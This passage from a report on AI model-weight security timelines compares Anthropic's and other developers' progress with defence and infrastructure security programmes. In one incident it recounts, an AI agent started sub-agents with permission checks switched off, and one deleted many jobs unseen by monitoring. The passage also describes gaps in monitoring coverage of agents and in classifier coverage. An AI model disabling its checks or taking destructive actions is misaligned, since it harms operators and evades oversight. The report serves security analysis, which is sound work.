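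| Chips with the needed features | 36 | "Years", according to Thiergart and colleagues |
| Staff vetting | 12 | About 8 months for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, from ClearanceJobs; the rest is for setting up the scheme |
| Network and research software | 18 | One to two years, a goal mentioned by Thiergart |
| Final testing | 9 | None |

If the first four tasks start on the same day, testing can begin only when the slowest, the chips, is finished after 36 months. The programme therefore takes 36 + 9 = 45 months. Doing the tasks one at a time would take 30 + 36 + 12 + 18 + 9 = 105 months, or almost nine years. A developer that starts those four tasks together in January 2027 would finish in October 2030, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

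If the software team worked three times as fast and finished in 6 months, the total would still be 45 months, because the team would then wait 30 months for the chips instead of 18. Getting the chips a year earlier, at 24 months, would cut the total by only 6 months, to 39, because the building would still take 30 months.

The time assumed for the chips determines the result, but it is the least well-supported number in the table because nobody has published a duration in months. The building could also take much longer than assumed. If the site needs a transformer with a lead time of 210 weeks, or about 48 months, the programme takes at least 57 months however quickly the chips arrive.

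In practice, the tasks also depend on one another more than the example allows. Engineers must know how much power and cooling the chips will need before they can finish designing the building, and they can't install the network until the rooms exist. With the assumed durations, the work would therefore take at least 45 months.

### Why an existing data centre is a different job

A developer that already has a data centre doesn't need to wait for transformers, but almost everything else is harder than in a new building. The draft standard calls for protection against stray signals to be designed into the construction as far as possible, since a continuous shield has to pass behind and beneath whatever is already installed. Area Development expected that some existing SCIFs would need to be demolished back to the bare shell to meet the new shielding rules. Government agencies generally planned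 to allow four to five years for such upgrades, even though those rooms already met the old standard.

An existing building is also harder to check, because no security staff supervised the earlier work on it. On a new site, guards can control who works there, and photographs record what goes into the walls. In a finished commercial data centre, an inspector may have to open the walls to see what is inside.

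Hardware also adds time, because chips without the required features can't gain them later and the developer has to replace them. The developer also has to switch off whatever part of the site the builders are working on. Defence contractors can sometimes rent another SCIF during such work, but a developer would need a spare secure data centre. In 2025 Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the leading AI systems and defend them against the strongest states. Nevo proposes a feasibility study of which existing sites could be converted.

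How bad this is depends on whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks, which Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled. They also don't know how strictly sites must separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. Shielded racks could go into a working data centre a few rows at a time. If an enclave needs a separate building, a developer may do better to leave the old site as it is and build a new one.

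## How quickly have AI developers strengthened their security so far?

AI developers have tightened the security of their existing software and cloud systems within months, but they have been much slower to isolate their networks and add physical protection. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, was secure against the best state attackers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed record. It announced that it was protecting a model against criminals and industrial spies 20 months after its first written policy. In 2026 it completed most of a large round of security work in about three months, but a project to test isolated research networks slipped by four and a half months. Most of this record is Anthropic's own account, and the company withholds details that could help an attacker.

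### ASL-3, from September 2023 to May 2025

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for more dangerous models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. The third tier, ASL-3, has a security standard against theft of the weights and a deployment standard against misuse, mainly for making chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, although both are meant to protect against roughly the same attackers, such as criminal groups and industrial spies.

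The policy required ASL-3 only once a model became capable enough, so Anthropic didn't have to meet it immediately. Anthropic's online history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding security plan from 15 October 2024. The plan has 17 groups of measures, such as requiring at least two people to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved software on employees' computers, and using fake weights files as bait for intruders. Many of the measures were already in place. Only one group concerns physical security, and it consists of searching the premises for listening devices and intruders and testing whether someone could break in.

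On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 standard had to stop. The old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4 and put ASL-3 into effect. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described this as a precaution, because the company hadn't yet established that the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic might remove or adjust the protections if the model did not need them.

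ASL-3 therefore came into effect 20 months after the first policy and seven months after the detailed plan. Neither figure shows exactly how long implementation took, because the 20 months include time when no model needed the protection, and the seven months leave out the work Anthropic had finished before it published the plan. The standard also became easier to meet in the week before it took effect.

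People disagree about whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate espionage, but the weights sit on machines that belong to large cloud companies. Critics argued that the weights can't be safer than those companies' data centres, and that the companies' staff could probably get at them. One Anthropic employee responded that the standard does cover people at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no permission to access the weights. The employee's impression was that Anthropic met the standard in letter and spirit, but they said the decision wasn't theirs and they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing those checks.

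A mistake in the deployment half of ASL-3 shows that protections may not fully work from their activation date. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against misuse rely on classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that the biological classifiers blocked nothing in traffic from outside firms that rate the model's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, the month of activation, until April 2026, and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic took 11 months to notice because the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

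Anthropic later found no evidence of worrying misuse in that traffic, and the gap didn't expose the weights. But the gap means the deployment standard took at least 11 months to go from first use to full coverage. There is no public date for full coverage under the security standard.

### The hardening effort of spring 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed the whole company to put strengthening its defences ahead of other work, including research where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons. The company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using so many autonomous AI agents that the usual ways of controlling and monitoring access no longer worked well. Anthropic was also adding computing infrastructure too fast for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

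The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped training models to work on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic lists six results:

- fewer people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data
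- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it
- internal services that check each other's identity before they communicate
- the removal of old infrastructure settings and shared internal services
- tighter isolation of the environments in which the company runs its computing jobs
- closer monitoring of individual machines, so that unusual behaviour shows up as it happens

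Two to three months is very quick for changes of this kind across a large company, but the changes took a lot of labour. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did more than 37 years of work in total, although some of it went into reliability and privacy.

It is harder to judge how much safer the weights became, because Anthropic hasn't published the exit criteria or how many accounts lost or kept access. Also, only "most teams" had finished. If one of the remaining teams ran a system that held a copy of the weights, a thief could have targeted that system instead.

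The August risk report describes a remaining gap in Anthropic's monitoring. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company's logs and automated monitoring did not cover that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many other jobs, and Anthropic discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone. It then added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

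Anthropic then expanded this monitoring quickly. According to the report, in mid-July one monitor checked all the model's output from the most common agent tools, but another sampled only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. By the end of August, Anthropic was monitoring most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

### The isolated network that slipped

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this approach because the overall risk depends on several developers, so one company can't control it. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and a public list of dated goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic hopes the public deadlines will force its departments to work together.

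One goal was to launch "moonshot" security projects to explore ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic started two on 2 April 2026. The first would build a mock research environment under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks. The second would check that a model's answers come from the intended weights, which could reveal tampering.

The first phase of the mock environment had a deadline of 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on the broader hardening first. This extended the phase from about six weeks to six months. Anthropic also said that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

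On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes of its main research workflows and run real computing jobs in them to see how much productivity would fall. It had also examined which systems would take longest to adapt for isolated operation, listed the controls it would need, and begun adding some of them to its working systems. It had not done matching work on physical security because it had prioritised other work. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no date.

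The prototype is useful because lost productivity is one of the main objections to isolated networks, and hardly anyone has measured it. However, Anthropic didn't publish the result. The prototype also can't show how long a real isolated network would take to build, since it left out physical security.

The schedule in the previous section assumed 18 months for the network and research software, which is too low if Anthropic is right to doubt that isolation is feasible within two years. Even then, the network would delay the programme in that example only if it took longer than both the building and the 36 months needed for the chips.

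The roadmap's broadest security goal is for Anthropic to make "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements that protect its weights and training process by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added two areas to the list, the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform, because it was building more of its own data centres. The public roadmap leaves out some details, so outsiders can't check how long the list is or which improvements Anthropic would leave out.

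The date may also be later than Anthropic needs. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the deadline for the hardening goal is several months later.

### What went fast and what slipped

| Anthropic's work | Started | Finished or due | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
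| ASL-3 security standard | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months | In effect; whether it was fully met is disputed |
| Company-wide hardening | Early April 2026 | Early summer 2026 | Two to three months | Most teams met their exit criteria |
| Mock isolated environment, first phase | April 2026 | Due 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | Six months | Prototype without matching physical security |
| Checking that answers come from the right weights | April 2026 | Reported October 2026 | About six months | Prototype running on live systems |
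| Broad hardening list | By May 2026 | Due July 2027 | At least 14 months | Under way |

The fastest work changed settings, permissions and code on systems that Anthropic's own engineers controlled. The engineers did not have to wait for a supplier, a building inspector or a new generation of chips, and managers could add people by stopping other projects. Software goals elsewhere in the roadmap also went well. For example, Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own biological classifiers more than two months before the January 2027 deadline.

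The mock isolated environment was delayed because it needed the same staff as the hardening work. This differs from waiting for a transformer or a chip, and more money might not have prevented it, since the company had already moved people off products and research. Putting the hardening first was probably sensible, because it protected models Anthropic already had and the prototype did not yet protect anything. But if urgent work always comes first, the slow work needed for SL4 and SL5 will keep starting late.

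The slip shows how Anthropic ranked its projects, but not how long an isolated network takes when a company puts it first. There is even less evidence about physical security, which Anthropic left out of the prototype and added to its hardening goal only in October 2026. The quick results of that spring are therefore a poor guide to how long SL5 would take.

### What the other developers promised and did

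In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. The promise was voluntary and had no deadline. Since then, these four and xAI have each published a safety framework that covers the security of weights.

**OpenAI** first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out what security was sufficient. It first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had tightened its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing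 model in January. The reported measures included keeping some technology on offline computers, using fingerprint checks at some doors and blocking internet connections by default unless they were approved. Anthropic listed a similar default block on its clusters among the results of its 2026 effort, so OpenAI may have been about a year ahead on this control, though the two measures may cover different systems.

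**Google DeepMind** has gone furthest in linking its plans to RAND's scale. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels to its Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024. They range from about SL2 for models that could help with certain cyberattacks or weapons to about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Google also warned that one company's security would be worth much less if others didn't follow. The recommendations apply when a model reaches a given capability, and the framework sets no date by which Google must be ready for SL4. Google may have an advantage because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it depends less on outside suppliers for the parts of the work that take longest.

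**Meta** said in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework that it would stop developing a model with "critical" risks, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could decide that the controls needed against a state are not commercially practicable, because they are expensive and disruptive. It has also publicly released the weights of many of its models, so theft of those models is no longer a concern.

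**xAI** set the most limited goal. In a draft framework of February 2025, it planned security good enough to stop a motivated attacker who was not working for a state. By August 2025, it wrote that it had put this security in place. Anthropic took 20 months to announce protection against similar attackers, compared with xAI's six, but xAI published little evidence and may already have had much of the security when it wrote the draft.

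Anthropic has published a dated account of its missed deadlines and finished work, but none of these four companies seems to have done the same. Anthropic may look slower simply because it discloses more of its delays.

### The position in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, who has looked into both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

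Anthropic objected to how the newspaper described the reviews, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since many SL3 controls can't be seen from outside, such as limits on how many people can copy the weights or the rule that two people must approve a change to sensitive code. But an outsider can also miss weaknesses. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have seen that its classifiers were off for a large group of users. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low.

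Anthropic's own risk report, published on 14 August, supports the reviews' main conclusion. In an appendix on weight security, the company said its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using new chains of zero-days. It added that no leading developer was secure against these attackers and that it was investing heavily to become so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that security was "still stuck at ASL-3" even though the company now had an unreleased internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model available to outsiders. ASL-3 had been in effect for about 15 months by then, and the models it protected had improved a great deal.

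The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware login keys and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. At least four of the ten were in the October 2024 plan, so Anthropic carried out important parts of it. But it blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, and the commentary *Reading It For The Cybers* notes that readers can't tell which six. None of the ten obviously requires a new building or a new kind of chip.

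Anthropic could meet its own ASL-3 security standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3. The attackers SL3 is meant to stop include disgruntled employees, while ASL-3 has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. SL3 might therefore cover an engineer who knows the systems well and wants to steal the weights, and ASL-3 might not.

Progress between RAND's levels looks slow. Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were moving from SL2 to SL3 in May 2025. Nineteen months later, the two companies in the report were at or just below SL3. One of these judgments was informal and the other came from outside the companies, so we can't calculate a precise speed from them. But if both are roughly right, the developers spent more than a year and a half on a single level, one that required no new chips or specially shielded buildings.

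The next steps would be harder. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict staff access. Anthropic has made quick progress only on staff access. These measures could also slow the companies' work on new models. Rosen also wants the US government to be more involved, arguing that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist security expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more on their own and that the law should require them to.

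## How long did defence and government security programmes take?

The US government has often taken a decade or more to implement known security measures. Federal agencies had until October 2008 to give all their staff smart cards and begin using the cards' electronic features, but in early 2015 civilian agencies required only 42 percent of users to log in with one. The Pentagon gave its contractors until the end of 2017 to meet a security standard, and it still relies mostly on them to report their own compliance. The only rapid progress came in the summer of 2015, when civilian agencies raised card use to 72 percent within weeks of a disastrous breach.

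None of the four programmes below has a firm date on which someone verified full coverage.

| Programme | Threat recognised | Measure decided | Original deadline | First deployed | Full coverage verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on US nuclear weapons in NATO | Late 1960 | June 1962 | None known | Early 1960s | No firm date |
| Smart cards for federal staff | By August 2004 | August 2004 | October 2008 | First cards by October 2006 | Not by July 2015 |
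| Security standard for defence contractors | By 2007 | August 2015 | December 2017 | No reliable date | Planned for November 2028, now open |
| Zero trust in the Defense Department | By May 2021 | November 2022 | September 2027 | 2024, in one Navy cloud system | Not yet |

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some loaded on allied aircraft, with only a few American guards to prevent misuse. Members of Congress toured the bases late that year and came back alarmed. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

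During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the White House was already pressing the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, to develop the locks faster. In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in *Permissive Action Links* (1962), with estimated costs and completion dates for each. Kennedy chose one eight days later. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962), he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon then in NATO commands or sent there later, whether American or allied forces held it.

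The completion date is less clear. A common account puts it in September 1962, only three months after the order. But the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) dates from the following March, and officials are unlikely to have given the highest national priority to a programme they had already completed.

Kennedy also had some leverage over the armed forces. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to the European allies until plans for the locks were under way, which gave anyone who wanted more weapons in Europe a reason to want the locks.

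Many commanders disliked the locks because a jammed lock or a late code could make a weapon useless in war. This objection carried more weight in the forces that Kennedy's order left out. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Pentagon put off a decision about locks for its new land-based missile until it had a feasibility report. Strategic bombers mostly got locked weapons in the 1970s. The Navy worried that a submarine might be out of contact with Washington when it needed the code, and its submarine missiles had no comparable control until the 1990s, some 30 years after the order for Europe.

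Sources also disagree about whether the Minuteman locks did anything at first. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had installed the locks but set the codes to eight zeros. By his account, until 1977 the launch checklist told crews to check that the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Both could be right if zeros on the dials meant that the lock was not in use, rather than that the code was eight zeros. Nobody seems to have published records that would settle the question. If Blair was right, a count of installed locks would have shown full coverage for years when the locks gave no protection.

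### Smart cards for federal staff

President Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12 (HSPD-12) in August 2004 because many federal staff identity cards were easy to forge, steal or alter (GAO, 2008). The directive led to a standard smart card, the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, which holds biometric data and cryptographic keys. The card can open a door and, with a PIN, log its holder in to a network. An intruder who has stolen only a password can't get into an account that requires the card.

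The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, set a series of October deadlines. Agencies had to begin issuing cards by 27 October 2006. FCW's *Reality of HSPD-12 settles in* (2006) reported that an agency could comply by issuing one card to one employee. By October 2007, agencies had to have issued cards to everyone with 15 years of service or less. By the last deadline, in October 2008, all of the more than two million employees and contractors had to have cards, according to Nextgov's *Agencies fall short on HSPD-12 deadline* (2007).

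Agencies fell far short of the target. In April 2008, with six months left, Nextgov's *GAO* (2008) reported that only 3 percent of employees and contractors had cards. None of the agencies reviewed had met the 2007 deadline. GAO put much of the blame on OMB, which had emphasised issuing cards over using them. Most of the agencies had no plans for the electronic login functions, and they could not yet buy suitable products for some functions.

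By 2011, agencies had issued most of the cards. Route Fifty (2011), reporting on a later audit of eight agencies, described substantial progress in issuing cards, fair progress in using them to enter buildings, and limited progress in using them to log in to networks. Agency officials told GAO that they lacked money for the remaining work, and agencies also had too little assurance that they could trust one another's cards. OMB had issued new guidance stressing the cards' electronic functions in February 2011, six and a half years after the directive.

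In June 2015 the US government's Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that intruders had stolen staff records. The theft turned out to include background-check files on more than 21 million people, with details of their finances, relatives and foreign contacts. The intruders had used login details stolen from a contractor, which would have been much less useful if OPM had required the card.

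Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, gave agencies 30 days to fix their most urgent weaknesses. They had to patch critical flaws, cut the number of privileged users (administrators who can change systems or reach large amounts of data), and require strong login, above all for those users. At the end of July he reported the results for civilian agencies:

- Use of strong login among all users rose from 42 to 72 percent.
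- Among privileged users, it rose from 33 to nearly 75 percent.

The agencies gained 30 percentage points in weeks, after gaining 42 in almost eleven years. This comparison may overstate what the sprint achieved a little, because the agencies supplied the numbers themselves and the starting figures came from the previous quarterly report, so some of the gain may have come before the 30 days began. At the end of the sprint, more than a quarter of users still didn't have to use strong login.

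The sprint was fast because staff already had cards and much of the supporting equipment was in place, so many agencies mainly had to change settings and stop accepting passwords. The SL5 Task Force's six-month switch-on depends on the same kind of preparation. But federal agencies took about seven years to issue most of the cards, then left many unused for login for several more years.

### Defence contractors' networks

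The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information, the government's term for material such as technical drawings that isn't classified but would still help an enemy. The Pentagon's work with selected companies to protect this information dates back to 2007, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

In August 2015 the Pentagon told contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the US standards agency. The list now has 110 items, including two-factor login and staff training. The rule took effect at once, but companies objected, and four months later the Pentagon gave them until 31 December 2017 to comply.

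For years after the deadline, the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. A company could even count as compliant if it had a written plan for the controls it still lacked. In early 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government took 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that when the inspector general checked ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were in violation. These audits covered too few companies to give a failure rate for all 200,000, but ten violators out of ten is a very bad result more than four years after the deadline.

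In 2019, Congress told the Pentagon to create a consistent framework for contractors' security. The Pentagon developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. At the first level, companies assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. At the second, most companies with sensitive defence information would have to pass an inspection by an approved private organisation every three years. The third adds 24 requirements aimed at skilled, persistent attackers such as foreign states, and a government team checks compliance.

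The Pentagon issued a first version of the scheme in 2020. Small firms, which make up about three-quarters of the suppliers, complained about its cost and complexity, and the Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021. It took nearly three more years to finalise the main rule, in October 2024, and another year to start putting the requirements into contracts. The first phase began on 10 November 2025, almost six years after Congress acted, and again only required companies to assess themselves. Outside inspections would follow in November 2026 and the level aimed at state attackers in November 2027. The scheme would cover all relevant contracts from November 2028, more than 13 years after the original rule.

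The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before the inspections started, and began a 60-day review. Contracting officers had to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements. The Department of War's *About CMMC* describes the programme as paused in its first phase, with self-assessments and some government-led checks.

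Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, blamed high costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The shortage was predictable. At the end of 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. If only a tenth of the Pentagon's contractors needed an outside inspection, each organisation would have to carry out about 217 inspections in every three-year cycle, or more than one a week. In March 2026, GAO criticised the Pentagon for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials had told GAO that they could waive the requirement if necessary, and GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the scheme.

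The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. CSIS cites a Pentagon estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment, of which roughly $31,000 goes to the assessors. The Small Business Administration estimates up to $594,000, but that includes the cost of securing the network. Contractors should have paid for most of that security by 2017. If many of them still have to pay for it, they signed contracts promising protections they didn't have.

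Davies made a better argument in September, when she said that compliance is only a check at one point in time and that security has to keep pace with the threat, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of NIST's requirements, although NIST published a new one in May 2024, and updating the training and exams could take up to a year after any rule change. However, an outside check every three years still reveals more than a company's own assurance. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, told the Pentagon that there is "absolutely no substitute" for outside checks.

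Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the review task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. These include clearer marking of sensitive information and perhaps a narrower restart of the second phase, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems. The Pentagon had approved none of the steps and had set no new date.

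### Zero trust in the Defense Department

A traditional network checks people at its edge and then lets them move around mostly unchecked. Under zero trust, managers assume that an intruder is already inside, so the network keeps checking every user and device (DefenseScoop, 2024). In May 2021, after Russian spies had entered several federal agencies through a software update, the president ordered agencies to plan for zero trust. Google had already worked this way for years.

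The Pentagon's strategy, published in November 2022, lists 45 capabilities. A part of the department reaches the "target level" when it has completed 91 activities. The deadline is 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. In May 2024 officials said they had orders to go significantly faster.

The newest department-wide figure seems to be from February 2025. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* reported that the department's 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities. Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the office in charge, said they were doing well but "not anywhere close to being done".

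The strategy was then 27 months old, and 31 months remained. The department had completed about half a percentage point a month and would need about 2.8 points a month to finish on time, more than five times its earlier pace. It should finish sooner than late 2038, the date implied by the old pace, because the early months went largely into planning and one purchase can complete the same activity in many places. But the department has published nothing since that shows it has sped up enough to meet the deadline, and it now has less than ten months left.

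DefenseScoop's *With 2027 deadline looming, DOD moves into implementation phase* reported that 35 full-time staff spent three and a half months reviewing 39 plans from agencies and components. The review took about ten person-years, or three person-months per plan, before anyone had tested a network.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) named identity management and data tagging as the main difficulties. To check every request, a network needs labels on the data and a reliable record of who each person is and what they may see. The Pentagon has millions of users and decades of unlabelled files in systems that different services bought separately. Newer systems have been easier. The Navy reported in 2024 that Flank Speed, its cloud system for email and office work, had completed all target-level activities three years early. It runs on recent commercial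 software that already had many of the necessary functions.

### Why self-reports failed and when agencies moved fast

Self-reporting failed most clearly among the contractors. Companies that admitted a gap risked losing work, and those that claimed compliance were rarely checked. The government can sue companies that make false claims to get paid, but that risk evidently wasn't enough to make the earlier reports reliable. Ramish and Prince (2026) warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the legal risk may now increase. AI developers that accredit themselves, as the draft SL5 standard would allow, would have a similar incentive to overstate their security, and no comparable law applies to them unless they sell to the government.

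The smart-card figures were misleading for a different reason. Agencies probably counted their cards correctly, but issuing cards does not protect a network that still accepts passwords. The zero trust figures could have a similar problem, because an office can complete a listed activity without anyone having tested its defences by trying to break in.

Exemptions tended to go to those who found the measure most inconvenient. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands but left out the missiles and submarines whose commanders objected most strongly. CMMC reasonably exempts suppliers of off-the-shelf products, but it also lets senior officials waive assessments that might delay important purchases. An irreplaceable supplier is the most likely to get such a waiver, and may also be the most valuable target for attackers.

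A breach can speed up security work, as it did in 2015, but it doesn't always. The 2018 theft from the Navy contractor helped bring about CMMC, yet more than eight years later the Pentagon still hasn't made outside inspections a general requirement. In 2015, federal agencies already had the cards, and one official could set a deadline for all of them. Under CMMC, contractors had to buy equipment and hire staff, and the Pentagon had to write rules for 200,000 companies and find people to inspect them.

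A breach wasn't always needed to prompt action. Nobody had stolen an American nuclear weapon when Kennedy ordered the locks. He acted on a warning, gave the work priority and withheld new weapons from the allies until plans for the locks were ready. Acting before a theft is the more useful precedent for anything that an owner can't get back. The 2015 sprint made later thefts harder, but it couldn't recover the files already taken from OPM. A developer that improved its security only after losing its weights would have the same problem.

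## How long did critical infrastructure take to adopt new security rules?

Operators of critical infrastructure have taken from 19 months to more than 20 years to adopt new security measures. American airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors within 19 months of the attacks of September 2001. Nuclear power plants had almost nine years to comply fully with their cyber security rule, and inspectors then took until 2021 to check them all. Some port facilities still don't have to use electronic readers for the identity cards that Congress ordered in 2002.

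In the defence programmes, the government was securing its own systems or those of its suppliers. In critical infrastructure, a regulator wrote the rules and mostly private companies carried them out. Either side could cause delay, so it helps to time the rule-writing and the implementation separately.

| Programme | Threat recognised | Measure decided | First deployed | Full coverage verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
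| Cyber security at nuclear plants | 2001 | March 2009 | By the end of 2012, on the most critical equipment | July 2021, from samples |
| Cyber security on the power grid | 2003 | January 2008 | 2009 to 2010 | No firm date |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | September 2001 | November 2001 | 2002 | April 2003, on US airlines |
| Port workers' card and readers | By November 2002 | November 2002 | Cards in 2007 | Some readers not due until May 2029 |

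### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, warned plants about cyber attacks in 2001, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cyber Security Roadmap* (NRC, 2012). It ordered some protections in 2002 and 2003, proposed a permanent rule in October 2006 and issued it in March 2009. The rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to provide "high assurance" that the digital systems they use for safety, security and emergency response are protected. NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) equates this with reasonable assurance of adequate protection, which is a weaker standard than "high assurance" suggests.

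The rule set no date for finishing, so each plant proposed its own schedule. Most plants committed to about 147 controls, and they had identified hundreds or even thousands of digital devices to protect, according to NRC's *Description of Milestones 1–8*. A plant with 1,000 devices would have up to 147,000 combinations of device and control to consider. Because the proposed finishing dates varied so widely, the NRC and the industry agreed on seven interim milestones for every plant to reach by 31 December 2012. They required each plant to:

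- set up a cyber security team and identify every critical system and device
- install firewalls or one-way links between the more and less secure parts of the network
- control USB sticks, laptops and other portable equipment
- watch for signs of tampering
- apply technical controls to a small set of critical equipment and check that they work

US nuclear plants had to protect their most critical equipment by the end of 2012, five years before the general deadline at the end of 2017. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspection Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014) explains that sabotage of this equipment could damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. The early milestones also made the rest of the plant harder to attack, because they addressed network connections and USB sticks, through which malware often arrives. An eighth milestone covered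 the remaining equipment and protections.

An AI developer could copy this approach only in part. A plant becomes safer with each important device it protects, but partial protection does little for weights. The plants' one-way links also let readings out and stop commands from getting in, whereas a developer needs to keep weights from getting out.

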